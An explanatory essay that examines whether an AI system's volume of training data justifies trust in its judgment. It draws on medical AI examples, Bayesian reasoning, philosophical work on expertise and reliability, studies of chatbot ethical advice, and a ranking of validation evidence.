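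## Can the amount of training data justify trust in a system's judgment?

A model trained on cancers that radiologists missed might find tumors that they still overlook. A hospital deciding whether to use the model would want to know how far the size of its training set justifies trusting it. The argument that more training cases make a model's judgment more trustworthy rests on premises that are only partly true.

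Experts owe some of their skill to the number of cases they have seen. But the Norwegian radiologists seem to have stopped improving after their first 20,000 mammograms, and a stock picker can make thousands of decisions without learning anything reliable.

For a given type of model and kind of case, an AI usually judges better as it learns from more cases, until its error can fall no further. But exceptions are common. When Compton and colleagues added a second hospital's X-rays to the training data, accuracy for the worst-served group of patients fell in 43 percent of settings.

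AI systems have seen far more cases than any expert in some fields but not in others. Tesla's fleet has driven far more miles than any person, but the AI in Sweden's breast-screening trial learned from about as many examinations as a busy radiologist reads in a career.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Suppose a radiologist who has read 200,000 scans misreads 6 percent of new ones. An AI misread 11 percent after training on 200,000 scans and misreads 8 percent after training on 20 million. The radiologist learned from experience, and the AI improved with more data and has seen a hundred times as many scans, but the radiologist still judges better. The second premise is only that an AI improves on its own earlier performance, which doesn't make it better than a person, who may learn much more from each case.

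### How strong a clue is volume?

A large amount of training data doesn't prove that a system judges better than experts, but it can make that more likely. Suppose half of the systems sold for some task beat experts. Suppose also that 80 percent of the systems that beat experts learned from more cases than an expert sees in a career, compared with 60 percent of the other systems. Learning that a system had this much data then multiplies the odds that it beats experts by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, which raises the probability from 50 to about 57 percent.

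Now suppose the hospital compares the system with its own experts, in a test that 90 percent of the better systems would pass but only 10 percent of the others would. Passing multiplies the odds that the system is one of the better ones by 9, which raises the probability from 50 to 90 percent. These percentages are invented, but the point holds whenever many unsuccessful systems also had plenty of data, as Epic's first sepsis model did.

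### The best reasons for relying on volume

A large training set can include rare diseases that a doctor hardly ever sees. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, a doctor who sees 200,000 patients will meet about 20 people with it, while 100 million records would contain about 10,000. A test on 400 patients would probably include nobody with the disease, so in this case the training data can be informative when the test isn't.

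Trust in a system's judgment about a disease should depend on how many correctly labeled examples of that disease it was trained on, and the total number of training cases is a poor guide to that. KataGo, a Go program, played tens of millions of games against itself, but few of those games included the ring attacks that beat it. A hospital that cares about a rare disease should therefore ask the developer how many confirmed cases of it the training data contained. Ten thousand confirmed cases would be a much better reason for confidence than 100 million records of unknown content.

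The amount of training data has also predicted performance. PanDerm's scores rose as its developers added skin images, so a hospital that had tested one version of such a model could reasonably expect a version trained on more data to do somewhat better. The amount of data is a much weaker guide when comparing different kinds of judges. Goldberg's rule for reading personality tests came from only 861 patients, yet it was more accurate than any of the 29 clinicians.

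Experts also make mistakes, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from AI. That is a reason to test both on the same cases, but it doesn't make the number of cases either has seen better evidence of good judgment. A doctor who cites thirty years of practice instead of results is making the same kind of argument as a developer who cites 20 million scans.

The amount of training data is most useful as evidence of a system's judgment when a task is so new that there are no test results. Broad training prepared o1 well for reading emergency patients' records, so such training can be a good reason to try a system on a new task. However, a new task may also lack relevant training data. At the start of 2020, a hundred million chest X-rays would have included almost none from patients with COVID-19. A hospital can also often check a system's answers for a few dozen patients before anyone relies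 on the system.

### What happens when test results arrive

Suppose a hospital is considering a system that learned from 10 million scans. Mainly because of this number, the staff expect it to be right 85 percent of the time. They hold this belief about as firmly as if they had already watched the system judge 20 cases, getting 17 right and 3 wrong. They then test it on 400 of their own patients, and it gets 300 right. To update their belief, they add the imaginary cases to the real ones:

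(17 + 300) / (20 + 400) = 317/420, or about 75 percent

The original belief now makes almost no difference. It would have mattered more if the test had been smaller:

| Local cases tested | Correct | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85% |
| 4 | 3 | 83% |
| 40 | 30 | 78% |
| 400 | 300 | 75% |

If the hospital's doctors are right in 80 percent of cases of the same kind, the staff should prefer the doctors after the test, even though they should have preferred the system before it.

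It may seem odd to give 10 million scans the weight of only 20 cases. But the weight depends on how well the size of a training set predicts accuracy at a new hospital. Suppose similar systems with similar amounts of data have averaged 85 percent at new hospitals, with a standard deviation of *s*. Under a standard model for uncertain proportions (the beta distribution), the weight is:

0.85 × 0.15 / *s*² − 1

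A standard deviation of about 8 points gives a weight of roughly 20 cases. If the systems had performed much more alike, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the weight would be about 318 cases, and the same test would lower the estimate to 79 percent. A weight of millions would be justified only if accuracy were almost identical everywhere, and researchers have found that it varies far more than that.

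Suppose a hospital tests a system on its own patients, and the developer then announces that the system actually learned from 100 million scans. The staff should hardly change their estimate of its accuracy, because training data affects a system's answers by shaping its weights, and the test has already measured how well those weights work on the hospital's patients.

The size of the training set still matters if the test leaves out important cases, such as rare diseases. A large training set can also be a reason to doubt a test score, because a model trained on more of the internet is more likely to have been trained on the questions and answers of a public test.

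### How outsiders can choose between experts

Patients can't usually test a system on 400 cases. Philosophers have long studied the similar problem of how a layperson can decide which human expert to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give
- whether other experts agree with them
- appraisals by people who know the field, including formal credentials
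- signs of bias or a conflict of interest
- the experts' track records

Goldman counts work experience as a credential. Ten years at a good hospital is a reason to trust a doctor partly because colleagues who could recognize incompetence kept employing them. A large training set is not evidence of similar approval, because nobody has to check that a model is competent before training it on another million scans.

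Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence of expertise, and a layperson can check them. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't. People can check an AI's hurricane forecasts in the same way.

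Goldman also shows why agreement can be very weak evidence. Suppose an expert is right 80 percent of the time about yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is true. If you initially think both answers are equally likely, the expert's "yes" makes the odds of "yes" 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. If a second, independent expert of the same quality agrees, the odds multiply by 4 again, to 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94 percent. But if the second person repeats whatever the first one says, they are as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right. The probability then stays at 80 percent, however many people repeat the answer.

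One program labeled air under the skin as emphysema throughout the NIH's X-ray collection, so each new label repeated the same error. Likewise, agreement among several chatbots is weak evidence if they learned the same mistake from similar data.

Conflicts of interest are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published cancer drug studies, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Companies that advertise the size of their training data usually have a product to sell, so buyers have reason to want an independent test.

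### Reliability without an explanation

A doctor can usually give reasons for a diagnosis, while nobody can fully follow the calculations inside a large neural network. Some philosophers argue that this matters less than it seems, because medicine often relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they had a plausible theory that this would stop the cancer from returning.

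Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a view called computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is usually right, even if nobody can follow it. They discuss four signs of reliability:

- Developers have compared the system's results with known answers and with observations.
- The results don't depend on arbitrary features of the model.
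- Similar methods have a history of success or failure.
- Experts have evaluated the system.

The amount of training data isn't on this list, though it may help explain why a system passes these checks. Durán and Jongsma add that some insight into how a system works can contribute to confidence in it but isn't enough by itself. If a second program produces an explanation of how the first reached its answer, users still need a reason to believe that explanation.

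Justified belief in a result also isn't enough to justify acting on it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a system that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because of the drugs' side effects, and both would be putting safety first.

Suppose the system reliably estimates a baby's risk of infection at 15 percent. A doctor who thinks that failing to treat an infection promptly is nine times as bad as giving antibiotics needlessly should treat any baby whose risk is above 10 percent. One who thinks it is only four times as bad should wait unless the risk is above 20 percent. More training data might improve the estimate, but it can't show which doctor has weighed the harms correctly.

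In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues point out that such value judgments may be hidden inside the system. If it recommends a course of chemotherapy, the patient may be unable to tell whether it prioritized a longer life over less pain.

Véliz and colleagues also warn that a system's reliability may not last. A system might correctly learn that patients who live near a toxic factory are more likely to have severe cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the system may keep sending people from that area for unnecessary surgery. The mistake would be hard to notice, because a patient whose tumor would never have caused harm looks the same as one whom surgery saved. They argue that only randomized trials could expose it.

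### Does trust need more than accuracy?

Some critics think even a perfectly reliable AI wouldn't be worthy of trust. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, separates trusting someone from merely relying on them. A burglar may rely on a homeowner to leave for work at nine every Monday, but it would be strange to say he trusts her to. A patient who trusts a doctor expects the doctor to care about the patient's interests, and can blame the doctor for carelessness. Hatherley argues that people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them, because the systems have no motives and can't bear moral responsibility.

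If Hatherley is right, no amount of training data, nor even a perfect test score, could make a system trustworthy in this sense. But a patient choosing between two diagnoses mainly needs to know which is more likely to be right, and Hatherley accepts that AI systems can be reliable. The objection is stronger when something goes wrong, because the patient then needs someone to answer for the mistake. A hospital or developer can take on that responsibility even if the system can't.

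Other critics want reasons they can examine. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that preferring understandable systems to more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer understandable systems and that designers have to take this preference into account, since a more accurate system helps nobody if doctors ignore it.

A middle position comes from Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. If a system reliably outperforms you, it may seem best to replace your own opinion with its answer, because any compromise would move you toward the less reliable judge. Lange rejects this and holds that the system's answer should be added to the user's other evidence. In practice, the user should defer to a system with an established advantage unless one of four things is true:

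- The question is outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user knows something relevant that the system probably didn't consider.

Suppose a system estimates that a baby has a 10 percent risk of infection, or odds of 1 to 9. A nurse then notices a change in the baby's skin that is five times as common in infected babies as in healthy ones. If the system had no information about the skin or anything closely related to it, the odds rise to 5 to 9, or a probability of about 36 percent. A nurse who accepted the system's estimate would ignore this evidence, no matter how many babies the system had learned from.

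Lange admits that this approach is demanding. People may overrule a system for bad reasons, and doctors with access to GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone on the management cases in Brodeur and colleagues' study. The hospital would have to test whether a nurse's corrections help.

### Moral advice without an answer key

A language model can learn from more writing about ethics than any philosopher could read. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff credits language models with a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations. His reason is that a person can learn from only so many books and experiences, while a language model "basically knows the Internet".

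In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people recruited online to rate advice from GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. The raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, according to Scientific American's account of the preprint. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that people who read a dilemma quickly may reject an answer that Appiah had good reasons for giving.

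Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, addressed some weaknesses in this research. GPT-4o might have learned from some of the columns in Dillion and colleagues' test, so Meincke and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas published after its release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's answers so that it would write in a similar style, and included academics and clergy among the raters.

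Overall, people who saw both answers without knowing the source preferred GPT-4's 57 percent of the time. The experts chose GPT-4's 55.5 percent of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so the result could easily be chance. In a later experiment with laypeople, 53.7 percent of choices favored GPT-4 when the researchers hid the sources and 46.8 percent when they revealed them. The advice was the same, so people's choices depended partly on knowing the source.

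Writing style may matter too. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by university students and by GPT-4 without knowing which was which. The raters thought GPT-4's reasoning was better. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes this result to GPT-4's style. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their own study can't separate good advice from smooth writing.

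All these experiments measure whether a model seems like an expert. Goldman distinguishes having a reputation for expertise from knowing more truths about a subject than most people do. A bad weather forecaster with a good reputation will eventually be found out. But if a chatbot advises someone to tell a friend about an affair, nobody can later check whether the advice was right, because whether the friendship survives doesn't settle what the person ought to have done.

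In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Three-quarters compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the opinions of experts or online workers, even though reasonable people may disagree about the right answer. Only three papers tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information.

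Training on human opinions has the same problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early system that learned medical ethics from one professional ethicist. The ethicist rated how strongly each possible action affected four duties, such as respecting the patient's autonomy, and then chose the action they considered best. MedEthEx couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it could predict what that one ethicist would advise. More examples would have made it better at imitating the ethicist, but they wouldn't have shown whether the ethicist was right.

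Learning from everybody doesn't solve the problem either, because the most common opinion may be wrong. A model trained only on books from a society that accepted slavery would probably learn to accept it too, and training it on more of those books would only reinforce that.

Majority opinion can also hide disagreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that language models matched human judgments when most people agreed, but did not capture the range of views when people were divided. The models also drew on fewer values than people did. Prompting them to consider more values substantially reduced this gap, so they had apparently already learned about these values but weren't using them.

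Some researchers have recently looked for tests that don't need an answer key. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) checks whether a model still picks out the same moral considerations after changes that shouldn't matter. For example, if a nurse is deciding whether to tell a patient about a mistake, the nurse's name shouldn't affect which considerations are relevant. A model that fails is unreliable, but one that passes could still be consistently wrong. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a related worry, that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

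None of this shows that Appiah gives better advice than a chatbot, since philosophers don't have a track record that anyone can check either. Training on a wide range of text can still make a model useful. Its answers may include an objection you hadn't thought of, or an explanation of how people with different values would see your situation. You can judge these for yourself, so you don't have to trust the model's verdict.

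### Better evidence than volume

For questions that do have checkable answers, developers and users can collect much better evidence than a count of training cases. The main kinds are listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. **A test on held-back cases from the same source.** This shows that the system hasn't just memorized its training examples, but it can't reveal problems that the test cases share with them.
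2. **External validation.** Cases from other places and later periods show whether the system's accuracy carries over. The result is more convincing if the new cases resemble the intended use and the labels come from outcomes, such as biopsies.
3. **Tests for shortcuts.** These can catch misleading cues that work at every hospital, such as chest drains, which external validation would miss.
4. **A prospective trial.** Researchers decide in advance what to measure and then follow new patients, ideally assigning them at random to care with or without the system. This also shows how doctors respond to the system's advice and whether patients benefit.
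5. **Monitoring in use.** Staff keep comparing the system's answers with what happens to patients. This is the only evidence on the list about how the system is doing now, after any changes to the patients, the equipment or the system itself.

This order holds only if each study is done well and builds on the ones before it. A large external validation may be more informative than a small, badly designed trial. Monitoring can't replace earlier testing, because it finds problems only after they have affected patients.

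Monitoring can take a lot of work too. If a system's accuracy falls from 85 to 75 percent, a hospital needs to check about 110 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test. Detecting a fall to 83 percent would take about 2,600 cases. If the fall affects only patients with a rare disease, the hospital would need that many cases of the disease, and might have to pool records with other hospitals to find them.
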